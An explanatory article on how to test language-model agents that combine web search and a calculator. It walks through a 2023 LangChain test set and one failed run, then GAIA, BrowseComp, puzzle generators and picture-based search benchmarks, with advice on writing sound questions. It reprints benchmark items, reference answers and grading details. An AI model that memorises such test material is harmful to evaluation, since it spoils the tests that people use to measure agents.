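# Evaluating language model agents that combine web search and a calculator on multi-step questions

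## What a search-and-calculator agent does, and what a test of one consists of

A search-and-calculator agent is a language model connected to a web search engine and a program that does arithmetic. The program may be a simple four-function calculator or a full Python interpreter. Without tools, a model answers from what it learned in training, so it lacks information about later events. It also does arithmetic by predicting text, which can produce errors when the numbers are awkward. With the tools, it can look up a current figure and calculate with it exactly. Testing such an agent means giving it questions with known answers and checking its replies.

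The model is an agent because it runs in a loop. It reads the question, writes a line or two of reasoning, and names a tool and an input for it. A program outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then reasons again and either makes another tool call or gives its answer.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few worked examples of the loop in which a thought, an action and an observation (the tool's result) alternate. The model had three deliberately crude commands: one returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, another found the next sentence containing a given string, and the third submitted the answer. A thought only adds text for the model to read at the next step, which can help it plan, pick out what matters in a result, or recover from a failed search. On HotpotQA, a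 set of questions that need facs from two or more Wikipedia passages, the model with these tools matched the expected answer 27.4% of the time with thoughts and 25.7% without them. It scored 29.4% when it reasoned without tools, so access to search doesn't guarantee a better score, at least when the search tool is this weak.

LangChain, an open-source library for building programs around language models, packaged the loop so that a developer could start one in a few lines of code. Hugging Face hosts a copy of LangChain's prompt, which lays out the sequence Thought, Action, Action Input, Observation. The sequence can repeat any number of times before the Final Answer. The model picks a tool by reading a short description of each. In one LangChain example, the search tool is described as "useful for when you need to answer questions about current events", and the calculator's description is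 the same except that "math" replaces "current events".

### The parts of a test

Besides the question and the tools, a test needs a harness, which is the program that gives the model its prompt, runs its tool calls, and ends the run when the agent reaches its limit on steps, time or money. Yao and colleagues, for instance, allowed seven steps on HotpotQA.

Each question has a reference answer, which the test's creators treat as correct, though it may not be. A marker compares the agent's answer with it. The marker can be a person, a few lines of code that look for matching text, or a second language model, called an LLM judge. Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the marker accepts the agent's answer. The trace is the full record of one run, with every tool call, every result, the text in between and the final answer. Some test sets also store reference steps, which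 are the tool calls that the creators recorded as one way of getting to the reference answer.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses slightly different names. It calls a question a task, a run a trial, a marker a grader and a trace a transcript. It also separates the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs all the questions and adds up the grades. Its point that a score measures the model and the agent harness together is more important than the vocabulary.

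In one small example, Tan (2023), in *Enhance Google search tool SerpApi response*, changed what LangChain's search tool passes on from Google's results and posted the agent's answers from before and after. When asked about the top team in the English Premier League, the agent answered Liverpool before the change and Manchester City after it. A test report that gave only the model's name would omit this change to the tool.

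### Ten questions from 2023

LangChain also published one of the earliest public tests of this kind of agent. Its *Evaluation* guide described two problems developers faced. They often had no test data, because they could start building on a language model without first collecting any, and they had no good measure for free-text answers. LangChain opened a public collection of test sets to address the first problem. For the second, it suggested reading traces by eye or having a language model do the grading.

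The set for search and calculator, LangChainDatasets' *agent-search-calculator*, has ten questions. Two of them are rewordings of others, which leaves eight distinct problems.

| Question | Reference steps | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population of Canada as of 2023 | One search | About 38,625,801 |
| Distance from Paris to Boston | One search | About 3,435 miles |
| How many more points the 2023 Super Bowl had than the 2022 one | Two searches | 30 |
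| 153 to the power .1312 | Calculator | About 1.935 |
| 1213 divided by 4345 | Calculator | About 0.279 |
| Age of Dua Lipa's boyfriend, to the power .43 (two wordings) | Two searches, then calculator | About 4.937 |
| Total points in the 2023 Super Bowl, to the power .23 (two wordings) | One search, then calculator | About 2.683 |
| Height in inches of Kendall Jenner's boyfriend, to the power .13 | Two searches, then calculator | About 1.759 |

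Going by the reference steps, three questions need only search, two need only the calculator, and five need both. The Super Bowl comparison counts as search-only because its reference steps leave the subtraction to the model. Some questions involve unusual powers, such as the age of a pop star's boyfriend raised to the power .43, presumably to force the agent to use the calculator, since no web page lists the result.

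The set is now mainly of historical interest. Within the year, LangChain moved on to the four test environments in *Benchmarking Agent Tool Use* (2023), and later sets such as GAIA and BrowseComp are far harder. The set is still a useful example because a reader can take in the whole test at once, along with a recorded attempt at it.

### One run, step by step

That attempt is in LangChain's *Agent Benchmarking*, a notebook of code with its output. The agent ran on LangChain's default OpenAI model, which the notebook doesn't name, at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. Its search tool was SerpAPI, a service that returns Google results to programs. Its calculator was a LangChain tool called llm-math, which needs a language model of its own, according to LangChain's *Getting Started* guide, so the arithmetic also passed through a model before it was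 computed.

The second question in the set was "who is dua lipa's boyfriend? what is his age raised to the .43 power?" LangChain usually used questions like this for demonstrations, and the same guide includes one about the age of Leonardo DiCaprio's girlfriend, raised to the same power. In *Update getting_started with better example*, Holtkamp had already replaced one such question, about Olivia Wilde, because the agent was getting it wrong, and guessed that her dating life was "too tough to keep track of" for a simple example.

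The agent started with a sensible plan, writing that it had to find out who the boyfriend was and then do the calculation. It searched for "Dua Lipa's boyfriend" and got a fragment of text about Lipa and "Isaac, a model and a chef", who had dated on and off from 2013 to 2019. The agent took this man to be the current boyfriend and searched for "Isaac Carew age". The fragment contains no surname, so "Carew" must have come from the model's memory. The second search returned 36 years, and the calculator correctly calculated 36 to the power .43 as 4.6688516567750975. The agent's final answer named Carew as Lipa's boyfriend and gave his age and that number.

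The reference answer names Romain Gravas (the set's spelling), aged 41, and 41 to the power 0.43 is about 4.94. The judge marked the agent's answer incorrect.

| | Reference steps | Recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| First tool call | Search: Dua Lipa's boyfriend | Search: Dua Lipa's boyfriend |
| Second tool call | Search: Romain Gravas age | Search: Isaac Carew age |
| Third tool call | Calculator: 41^.43 | Calculator: 36^.43 |
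| Answer | About 4.94 | About 4.67 |

In the first row, the agent sent exactly the recorded query, so the two paths differ in the search results and in how the agent interpreted them.

### Where did the run fail?

The search tool was part of the problem. An early version of its LangChain code passes the model a single piece of text, taken from Google's answer box if there is one and otherwise from the snippet under the first result. The trace contains only one fragment, which suggests the tool still worked that way when LangChain recorded the run. If so, the agent never saw the second or third result. A person looking at the same Google page might have spotted a newer name within seconds.

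But the fragment did give 2019 as the end of the relationship. A careful reader would have searched again, and the agent could have done so. This seems to be a reading error that a poor search result contributed to. The calculator worked correctly and would have passed a test on its own.

The reference answer is itself weak because it depends on the date. Associated Press' *Dua Lipa and actor Callum Turner are married* (2026) gives Turner's age as 36. An agent that now took the question to be about Lipa's current partner would therefore arrive at 4.67, the same number the judge rejected in 2023, and would be marked wrong against the stored answer.

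The judge doesn't receive the trace. Its prompt, which Supermodel Tools' *eval_prompt.py* reproduces, tells the model to act as a teacher grading a quiz and supplies the question, the student's answer and the true answer. An agent that found the right man but got the last calculation wrong would get the same grade as this one, and an agent that guessed 4.94 would pass. LangChain's *How "Correct" are LLM Evaluators?* (2023) tested the judge later that year. On simple web questions, the judge graded every answer correctly with each of the four models tried, but the wrong answers in that trial came from unrelated questions, so they were easy to catch.

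To find the cause of a failure, someone has to read the traces. Yao and colleagues did this for 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from their agent. Of the answers marked incorrect, 47% were caused by faulty reasoning, including runs that got stuck repeating a step, and 23% by searches that returned nothing useful. Another 29% were right but didn't match the expected wording. Of the correct answers, 6% relied on invented facts or reasoning. They also found that some of the expected answers were out of date.

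A person who relies on an agent without supervising it usually sees only the final answer. Here that answer was one fluent sentence giving a name, an age and a result to sixteen decimal places, with no sign of doubt. A mistake about a singer's love life matters little, but comparing two loans also involves finding a figure and computing with it. Anthropic warns that an agent's mistakes can carry over from one step to the next and compound. If each of three independent steps succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only about 73% of the time. Anthropic also says that teams that don't test hear about failures from their users, after the harm has occurred.

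### What does "4 out of 10" say about the agent?

The judge marked four of the ten answers correct. This total is a weak measure of how well the agent combines search with arithmetic, which the set is meant to test. Half the questions need only one of the tools, so an agent could get four or five right without ever combining them.

The notebook narrows the estimate slightly. It prints two of the ten answers in full, one about Lipa and one about the population of Canada, where the agent gave 38,630,316 against a reference of "approximately 38,625,801". The list of incorrect answers follows the order of the questions and starts with Lipa, the second question, so the judge must have accepted the answer to the first, about Canada, despite the gap of 4,515 people. The other three correct answers are among the remaining eight questions, four of which need both tools. The agent therefore answered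 between zero and three of the five combined questions correctly.

The reworded questions make the total score even harder to interpret. Two of the ten marks depend on who Lipa's boyfriend is and two on the score of one football game, so the agent can lose a fifth of the marks because of a single bad search result.

Readers of the score also can't see some of the choices made in the harness. In the recorded version of LangChain's *Agent Benchmarking*, the code puts any question on which the agent crashes into a separate list and doesn't submit it for grading. Another version submits the error message as the agent's answer. The choice made no difference in the recorded run, because all ten questions were graded. If one of the six failures had been a crash, leaving it out would have raised the score from four out of ten (40%) to four out of nine (44%).

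## Writing questions that need both search and arithmetic

Half of LangChain's ten questions needed only one of the two tools, and one of the others had a reference answer that could last only as long as a singer's relationship. A writer can catch most faults of this kind before any agent attempts the questions. The aim is a question that an agent can't get right without finding something and then computing with it, and that has a single answer a marker can check at a glance. A workable procedure has five steps:

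1. Choose pages that are likely to survive and figures that have stopped changing. Name the page in the question if other pages give a different figure.
2. Chain the steps, so that the agent can't start the second search without the result of the first, and can't compute without both.
3. Make the answer one number or a few words, and state the unit and the rounding.
4. Have a second person answer the question without seeing the writer's answer. If the two answers differ, repair the question or delete it.
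5. Type the whole question into a search engine and read the first page of results. Then put the question to a model with no tools, which is a closed-book run. Delete the question if either attempt gives the answer.

A question writer can easily remove a search step by accident. The question about Dua Lipa's boyfriend requires searches in sequence, because an agent must learn his name before it can look up his age. Naming him to make the question clearer would have made the first search unnecessary.

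### Having people write the questions

In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2024) followed much the same procedure to produce 466 questions for general AI assistants. Some questions come with a picture or a spreadsheet. The team wrote a few examples and gave them to paid annotators with a list of rules. Each question had to rest on a source of truth, such as Wikipedia. The answer had to be a number or a few words, had to stay the same over time, and couldn't already be on the internet in plain text. Annotators also had to believe that an assistant's answer would really help someone. The team later added a rule that the source's website must allow AI assistants to read the page.

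The annotator then recorded the answer, the steps, the tools and the time. For a question about the number of people in a 2018 clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, the annotator listed eight steps and a time of eight minutes. The steps began with a Google search for "nih" and ended with scrolling down the trial's page to the enrolment figure.

Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels by number of steps and tools. Level 1 questions generally take at most five steps and one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 has no upper limit. The boundaries are loose, and the clinical trial question is in Level 1 even though it takes eight steps. The annotators recorded web browsing for 355 of the 466 questions, but coding, a category that includes calculators, for only 154. A GAIA score therefore only partly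 measures how well an agent combines search with arithmetic.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reproduces a GAIA question that needs both search and arithmetic, about how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the distance to the Moon at his record marathon pace. The wording specifies the Moon's closest approach, the Wikipedia page to use and rounding to the nearest thousand hours. Specifying the closest approach matters because the Moon's average distance is about 8% greater, enough to change the rounded answer. The question doesn't specify which of Kipchoge's records to use, but his official records and his unofficial run of just under two hours give results less than 300 hours apart, which all round to the same number.

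Writers can't reliably spot ambiguity in their own questions. When two new annotators answered each of 623 questions that the writers considered finished, both agreed with the writer on 55% of them, one did on 27%, and neither did on 18%. After allowing for the new annotators' mistakes, Mialon and colleagues counted 68% of the questions as valid, with 75% valid at Level 1 but only 47% at Level 3, the hardest level. Annotators could often fix a faulty question easily, for example by specifying which version of a web page to use. Writing, checking and repairing took about two hours per question, or over 900 hours for the final set.

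A question can be sound even when people's answers disagree with the reference answer. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 532 deliberately tedious tasks on four simulated websites, and the students who tried a sample of them got only 50.2% right. The researchers attributed the errors to missed instructions and miscounting, and found no unsolvable tasks in the sample.

Miyai and colleagues also found an easy way to look for faults after a trial run, which is to start with the questions that every agent failed. They took an older set of web tasks, WebArena, and reviewed the 229 tasks (out of 684) that three agents had all failed. In 134 of these, the instructions, the reference answer or the marking was at fault. One task was to buy the highest-rated product under $20 in a category. The reference answer was that the site couldn't sort by rating, so an agent that found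 and bought a product with a 100% rating failed.

GAIA also shows that questions can follow the writing rules and still be answered by a shortcut. Mialon and colleagues typed the finished questions into a search engine, and the first page of results was enough to answer 7.4% of Level 1 questions, but none at higher levels. GPT-4 with no tools answered 9.1% of Level 1, partly because it remembered facts that the annotators had looked up. The team used both figures as baselines, but someone who wants every question to require a search would delete the questions answered in these ways.

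The rules also make the questions sound unnatural, as Mialon and colleagues admit. Someone curious about Kipchoge and the Moon wouldn't specify a Wikipedia page and a rounding rule. Real questions are often vague, and a set with one correct answer per question can't measure whether an assistant does what a good one has to do, which is choose a sensible reading or say what it assumed.

On GAIA, GPT-4 answered about 15% of the questions correctly, even though the researchers picked its plugins by hand for each question, while the human annotators answered 92%. Two years later, the best run in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 64.8% on the 165 public questions.

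### Working back from an answer

For BrowseComp, a test set that OpenAI released in 2025, writers started from a fact and worked back to a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check.

Suppose the fact to look up is the name of Gemini 8, a 1966 NASA flight. A writer could ask which spaceflight lasted less than half a day, landed in the Pacific instead of the Atlantic as planned, and carried two people who later walked on the Moon. Anyone who has the answer can confirm it in a few minutes, but finding it may mean going through the flights one at a time, because the question contains no obvious phrase to search for.

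The drawback is that the writer knows the answer fits but doesn't know whether it is the only one that does. This is a small problem for a question about the crewed flights of the 1960s, because the whole list is short enough to check. But nobody can check every football match or scientific paper, so an agent could find a second valid answer and be marked wrong. Having a second person solve the question also helps less than it does in GAIA. If the question is hard enough, that person will often find no answer, which is little evidence of whether the answer is unique.

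This method puts nearly all the difficulty into the search. A writer who also wants arithmetic can ask for a number that depends on the hidden item, such as how much longer one flight lasted than another. The agent then has to find the item before it can calculate the answer.

### Letting a program write the questions

In *The Amazing Agent Race*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a program to write 1,400 puzzles. In each one, an agent starts at a Wikipedia page and follows a riddle through a series of stops, with 19 tools including web search, maps, weather records and Python.

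To make a puzzle, the program picks a random article from the 100,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia pages and collects the pages it links to. GPT-4o plans a route through them, and the program fills in the stops. Some stops are facts to read off a page, some are short series of tool calls (get a town's coordinates, then its elevation), and some are small transformations, such as taking the next prime number. The program tries each series of tool calls on the live services, drops those that fail, and connects the remaining stops. It also adds branches to 600 of the puzzles. It then runs the whole route to compute the reference answer, and GPT-4o rewrites the route as a riddle that doesn't directly name the Wikipedia pages or the tools. The program discards the riddle if it no longer implies the same answer.

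The program's main advantage is that it can make many puzzles, including new ones whenever old ones leak. It can also set their length and complexity in advance. Mialon and colleagues doubted that automation could keep questions varied and interesting, and these puzzles are indeed very unlike anything a person would ask an assistant.

When a program writes the questions, ones that make no sense can also go undetected. Kim and colleagues introduce their work with an example about the difference in elevation between the birthplaces of Apple's founders. Their solution subtracts San Francisco's elevation of 16 metres from Green Bay's 177 metres to get 161 metres. But Steve Wozniak was born in San Jose, and Apple had a third founder, Ronald Wayne, who came from Cleveland, so "the difference" isn't well defined. This is an illustration and may not be one of the 1,400 puzzles, but a second person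 with a browser would have caught the problems quickly. A program also builds the puzzles in *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), but at least one person solved each of them. That seems a sensible safeguard, even if it gives up some of what automation saves.

The single-digit answer is another weakness. The last stop reduces everything to a digit from 0 to 9, which is easy to mark, but an agent that guesses will be right a tenth of the time. If the rule is to take the last digit and an elevation changes from 161 to 162 metres, the answer changes from 1 to 2, which casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' claim that this step also absorbs small changes in live data.

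The riddles also let agents guess information they were meant to look up. If a riddle hints at a place, for instance, an agent can send the place straight to the map tool and skip the page that reveals it. On the branching puzzles, between 14% and 21% of all runs reached the right digit after visiting fewer than 30% of the required pages. At the hardest level, such runs accounted for 88% of the correct answers.

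Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, solved 26.0% of the easiest branching puzzles and 35.9% of the hardest. Since the longer puzzles turned out easier, their later steps probably depend less on the earlier ones than the design intended. Kim and colleagues argue that the shortcuts reflect real reasoning, since these runs got 60.9% of the intermediate values right. That is a fair defence of the puzzles as a test of whether an agent can work out an answer somehow, but a poor defence of them as a test of search.

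### Chains and branches

Kim and colleagues added the branches because they thought the structure of earlier tests was too simple. In a simple chain, each step uses the result of the one before. In a branching puzzle, two lines of work start from the same result, and a later step merges them. For example, an agent might find a town, look up its elevation and the number of restaurants nearby, and then combine the two numbers.

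Most items in six earlier benchmarks are reportedly simple chains, with an average of roughly two to five steps. The share of simple chains is 55% for NESTFUL, 62% for T-Eval, 94% for TaskBench, and 100% for ToolBench, ToolHop and GAIA.

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure for GAIA rather than measuring it. GAIA doesn't record which steps depend on which, so they took the annotators' step counts and treated every question as a chain. The Kipchoge question is a counterexample, because his pace and the Moon's distance can be looked up independently and are combined only in the division. A person's list of steps always looks like a chain because people do one thing at a time. The general finding is still plausible for the other five sets, which had recorded tool calls to analyse.

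Branching matters because an agent has to keep one result while it works on another, then use each in the right place. According to the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), agents often fail on such tasks because they get the dependencies between steps wrong, even when each choice of tool looks reasonable.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Their main finding is that agents use tools well but are bad at finding the right pages. Across the set-ups they tested, navigation errors made up 27% to 52% of runs, while tool errors stayed below 17%. The breakdown below shows the percentage of runs for Codex CLI with GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model.

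| Puzzles | Navigation error | Tool error | Computation error | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chains, easiest | 5.0 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Simple chains, hardest | 52.0 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 24.0 |
| Simple chains, all | 30.9 | 8.6 | 27.4 | 33.1 |
| Branching, easiest | 24.0 | 9.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 |
| Branching, hardest | 59.2 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 34.8 |
| Branching, all | 47.3 | 3.8 | 18.2 | 30.7 |

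The error definitions favour the headline result. A failed run counts as a navigation error if the agent visited fewer than half of the required pages, whatever else went wrong. It counts as a tool error only if the agent visited enough pages but completed fewer than half of the tool steps. A tool step counts as complete if the agent calls the expected tools, even with the wrong inputs. In one run the agent visited 1 of 14 required pages and still received a full score for tool use. All other failures count as computation errors, including misreading a figure or putting the right figure in the wrong place.

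For someone writing short questions, the most relevant results are those for the easiest chains, which average about five stops, similar to many GAIA questions. On these chains, only 5% of runs failed on navigation, while 40% failed after the agent had found most of the pages and called most of the tools. Navigation had overtaken computation as the most common cause of failure by the time simple chains averaged about 19 stops and branching puzzles about 15. A writer who wants to test arithmetic should therefore keep the chain short, or failures to find pages will obscure the arithmetic errors.

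### Does the agent need a calculator at all?

A question can involve arithmetic without requiring a calculator, because current models can do much arithmetic in text. Miyai and colleagues tested this on 215 of their tasks that involve calculation. They gave the agents the address of an online calculator and told them they could use it. Claude Sonnet 4 used it 118 times and scored 33.0% both with and without it. GPT-5 used it twice, and its score fell from 50.2% to 47.4%.

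The paper's main explanation is that the models rarely tried the calculator. That fits GPT-5 but not Claude Sonnet 4, which used it often and gained nothing. Miyai and colleagues also saw agents use the calculator for sums too simple to need it, which fits Claude Sonnet 4's result better. GPT-5's score fell by about six tasks. Its two uses of the calculator can't account for that, so most of the drop is probably ordinary variation between runs.

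Calculation caused only a minority of the errors in these tasks. GPT-5 tended to miscount posts, skip pages or fail to sort a list, but it made very few calculation errors. In one task it averaged prices across more than 100 categories and was wrong only in the second decimal place. Gemini 2.5 Pro made calculation errors noticeably more often when it had to add or multiply more than fifteen numbers.

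A calculator made more difference in a test of pure computation. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, had a program generate problems ranging from sums to Sudoku, and ran models on them with different tools. These are GPT-5's scores, in percent:

| Problems | No tools | Calculator | Python | Web search | All three tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.4 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
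| Medium | 61.6 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 61.9 | 81.6 |
| Hard | 50.3 | 58.4 | 67.2 | 50.8 | 71.8 |

In *BeyondBench*, a simple calculator helped most with plain arithmetic, raising GPT-5's score from 82.4% to 98.2% on multiplication and from 78.6% to 96.8% on division. It hardly changed the sorting score (87.2% to 87.4%), while Python raised it to 96.4%. Web search barely helped on any task, as one would expect, because each problem contains everything needed to solve it. The benchmark therefore can't measure how well an agent calculates with figures it has to find.

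Some of the apparent benefit of combining tools in the last column may come from letting the model think for longer. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, scored 58.3% on easy problems without tools, 71.8% with Python and 96.2% with all three tools, although the calculator and web search added little on their own. Elsewhere in the paper, its score on easy problems rises from 52% to 96% with a larger reasoning budget.

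These results can be reconciled. The arithmetic problems in *BeyondBench* use lists of 8 to 64 numbers, which leaves many chances for mistakes. Miyai and colleagues' agents first had to gather their numbers from web pages, and they usually went wrong before the arithmetic became a problem. Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones probably need a calculator even less.

A single division won't force an agent to use its calculator. LangChain raised people's ages to unusual powers, which makes the arithmetic awkward, but nobody needs to know the answer. Asking the agent to total a long column of figures is closer to real work. The writer can check whether the arithmetic needs the tool by running the questions with and without the calculator. If accuracy stays the same, the questions test search and reasoning, and the score shouldn't count as evidence about calculator use.

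### A worked example

Suppose a writer wants a question that requires two lookups, a unit conversion and a ratio, and starts with this draft: "How much longer was the next flight of the astronaut who made the first docking in space?"

A second person would find several faults. The flight was Gemini 8, which had two astronauts, Neil Armstrong and David Scott, and their next flights were different. "How much longer" could mean a difference in hours or a ratio. The draft also gives no rounding. A repaired version might read:

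"Find the first spaceflight to dock with another craft. How many times as long did its commander's next spaceflight last? Use the mission durations on English Wikipedia and round to one decimal place."

The reference steps are then:

1. Look up the first docking. It was on Gemini 8, with Armstrong in command, and the flight lasted 10 hours, 41 minutes and 26 seconds.
2. Look up Armstrong's next flight. It was Apollo 11, which lasted 8 days, 3 hours, 18 minutes and 35 seconds.
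3. Convert both durations to seconds, which gives 38,486 and 703,115.
4. Divide 703,115 by 38,486 to get 18.27, which rounds to 18.3.

The agent has to identify the commander before it can do the second lookup. It also has to convert units, because Apollo 11's duration includes days and Gemini 8's doesn't. Lengths or heights would have been a worse choice, because Wikipedia often gives them in both metres and feet.

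The writer can also work out in advance what the likely mistakes would produce.

| Wrong answer | Likely wrong turn |
|---|---|
| 22.5 | Followed Scott, the pilot, to Apollo 9 |
| 10.1 | Confused the first docking with the first rendezvous, on Gemini 6A, whose commander next flew on Apollo 7 |
| 2.7 | Used the three days planned for Gemini 8, which NASA cut short |
| 2.0 | Used Apollo 11's time on the Moon's surface instead of the whole flight |
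| 18.7 | Read 10 hours 41 minutes as 10.41 hours, and 195 hours 18 minutes as 195.18 |
| 18.0 | Counted Apollo 11's eight days and dropped the remaining hours |
| 0.1 | Divided the shorter flight by the longer one |

The answers 22.5, 10.1, 2.7 and 2.0 point to an error in search or reading, 18.7 and 18.0 point to an error in the conversion, and 0.1 points to an error in the ratio. In every case, a calculator would have correctly evaluated the expression it was given, as it did when LangChain's agent used the wrong man's age.

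Rounding to one decimal place exposes the mistake of the agent that dropped the extra hours, without penalizing an agent that sensibly ignored the seconds. With whole numbers, the first agent would get 18, the same as the correct answer, and its mistake would go unnoticed. With two decimal places, the second agent would get 18.28 instead of 18.27 and be marked wrong. A single-digit answer like those in *The Amazing Agent Race* would lose much of this information. For example, if only the last digit were kept, 18.7 and 2.7 would both become 7.

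This question might still fail the procedure's final check, because Gemini 8 and Apollo 11 are famous and a strong model may remember both durations and do the division without any tools. The writer could then keep the structure and use more obscure events, such as two ferry crossings with fixed historical times. The writer would also need to recalculate the table of wrong answers and have a second solver work through the new question.

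## Adding pictures that must be read before the search can start

The first fact needed to answer a question can be in a picture instead of in the text. For example, if someone photographs a piece of fruit and asks how much of it would provide a day's vitamin C, the agent has to recognise the fruit before it can search for the vitamin content. Image grounding means taking a fact from a picture, such as an object, the wording on a sign or a value on a chart, and using it in a search or a calculation. For a tester, the picture adds an early step where a mistake can make every later step wrong, and it also creates new ways for the agent to reach the right answer without using the picture.

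### Building a question around a picture

The fruit question is one of the examples that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave their question writers in *GTA*. A 23-year-old woman asks how many grams of the fruit in the photograph would meet the recommended US intake of vitamin C. The reference steps are to identify an orange, find on Wikipedia that oranges contain 53 mg of vitamin C per 100 g, find on a National Institutes of Health page that women need 75 mg a day, and calculate 75 ÷ 53 × 100, which rounds to 142 grams.

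The finished set has 229 tasks and 252 pictures, including receipts, menus, screenshots and handwriting. The agent has 14 tools, among them Google search, a calculator, a text reader, an object counter and a tool that describes pictures. Writers couldn't hint at a tool, which ruled out requests like "describe the image". If a question needed a search, the writer had to name a source or a date and save a screenshot of the page with the answer. Three annotators then ran the tools by hand to record the reference steps.

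GPT-4 got 46.6% of the questions with text answers right and GPT-4o got 41.5%, while none of the other 14 models reached 25%. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models themselves can read pictures, because most of them couldn't take pictures as input and relied on the tools to turn them into text, and Wang and colleagues discarded any question whose picture a tool misread. The questions test whether a model knows that it should look at the picture and how it uses the text that comes back. GPT-4 often didn't recognize that it should look. In 24 of the 62 errors that the team sorted by cause, it asked the user for more information, although the question and picture already contained enough.

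*GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept these short tasks and added long, open-ended ones. Leading models still solved fewer than half of the short tasks, according to a summary of the paper, and the best result on the long ones was 14.39%.

GTA supplies the picture with the question. *InterLV-Search* (2026) contrasts this approach with newer tests in which the agent has to find pictures during the search and use them to decide where to look next. MM-BrowseComp, a set of 224 hand-written questions from 2025, has questions of both kinds. *VSearcher* (2026) kept only the questions that come with a picture, which left 122, and a tester interested in that kind should report results on it separately. To guard against lucky guesses, MM-BrowseComp also has a strict score, which counts a right answer only if the agent also produced the required evidence. But Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026),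 in *VisBrowse-Bench*, object that the key evidence is often in videos or special files that an agent's tools can't open, so an agent can fail without having misread anything.

Song, Thai and colleagues (2025) wrote or commissioned the 111 questions in *BEARCUBS*, which an agent must answer using what it finds on the live web. Of these, 55 require pictures, video, sound or live interaction. One asks for the colour of the circle that appears on a music website when the visitor presses the C key. People who hadn't seen the questions before answered 84.7% of the full set correctly. In March 2025, Operator, an OpenAI agent that controlled a browser using images of the screen, answered 24.3% correctly. OpenAI's Deep Research answered 35.1% correctly, although it couldn't use the visual material.

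On the 55 visual questions, people scored 85.7%, Operator 12.7% and Deep Research 9.1%. Song and colleagues read Deep Research's traces and concluded that it had guessed. Operator could see the images and Deep Research couldn't, but Operator answered only two more questions correctly, seven compared with five. The test clearly separated people from agents, but it was too hard and too small to rank the agents by how well they read images. All of these agents are now more than a year and a half old.

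### How an agent gets around the picture

The wording of a question can let an agent guess what the picture shows. In the vitamin C question, an agent that never saw the photograph might well guess correctly that it shows an orange, because people associate oranges with vitamin C. An agent that mistakes the orange for a lemon could also pass, since lemons contain about as much vitamin C as oranges. A photograph of a less obvious food with an unusual vitamin C content would prevent both problems.

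This kind of leak is common in older picture tests. In *MMGist* (2026), models given only the text of the questions answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, which covers school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions. Some answer options were implausible whatever the picture showed, and other questions asked for facts the models already knew. Questions with free-form answers have no options to rule out, but a search agent can look up any clue in the text. *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* (2026) found that on several picture-search sets, agents with text search did about as well as agents with image search, or better.

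An agent can also avoid reading the picture by using reverse image search. It submits the picture and gets back pages that show the same picture or similar ones, often with the subject's name in the title. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier set, MMSearch, because an agent can use this tool without understanding the picture and then continue with text alone. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. A tourist who wants to know when a building opened doesn't care how the agent identified it. A test of whether the agent can see needs a photograph that has never been online, or a question about a detail that no page title would mention.

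Text on a web page can also let an agent answer a question without looking at the image or video. One draft BEARCUBS question asked how many times the player took damage in a game trailer, which was meant to require watching it. Deep Research instead found a forum comment saying that the "dude's health bar" never dropped, and correctly answered zero. Song and colleagues removed 13 questions that could be answered from text alone. Captions and file names cause the same problem, since an agent can tell what a photograph saved as "orange.jpg" shows without looking at it.

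### Checking whether the picture matters

The simplest way to check whether questions need their pictures is to run them without the pictures. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without pictures by its accuracy with them and calls the result a mirage score. The score was consistently above one half on the benchmarks it covers. It was slightly lower, at 0.45, on *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean questions on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.2% with the pictures and 20.4% without. When an agent is being tested, search should stay on, or the run will miss questions that the agent can answer without the picture by looking up a clue in the text.

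Another check replaces the picture with a written description, and what it measures depends on who writes the description. If a person writes an accurate one, the agent no longer has to read the picture, so any gain shows how much that step was lowering its score. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reworded about 1,800 picture questions to name their subject, and nearly every model's score rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. A description written by the agent's own model still contains that model's reading errors, so using one tests whether the agent does better with the picture itself than with a summary.

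In *VisSearch-Bench*, Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026) ran this second kind of comparison on 204 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. In every column, the agent saw any picture that came with the question. The columns differ only in how pictures it found later were handled.

| Model | No tools | Text search only | Found pictures as descriptions | Found pictures shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
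| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.98 | 5.88 | 6.37 | 7.35 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 1.96 | 8.33 | 14.71 | 15.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.96 | 12.25 | 19.12 | 22.55 |

The totals in the last two columns are close, but the results on many individual tasks changed. With descriptions, DeepSeek failed 20 tasks it had solved by looking at the pictures and solved 13 others it had failed. Wu and colleagues suggest that a description sometimes makes a crowded search easier to manage and sometimes omits the detail that matters. Since they ran each task once per setting, chance probably explains some of the changes too. The comparison also doesn't show whether the starting pictures matter. To check that, the team relied on human reviewers to look for shortcuts.

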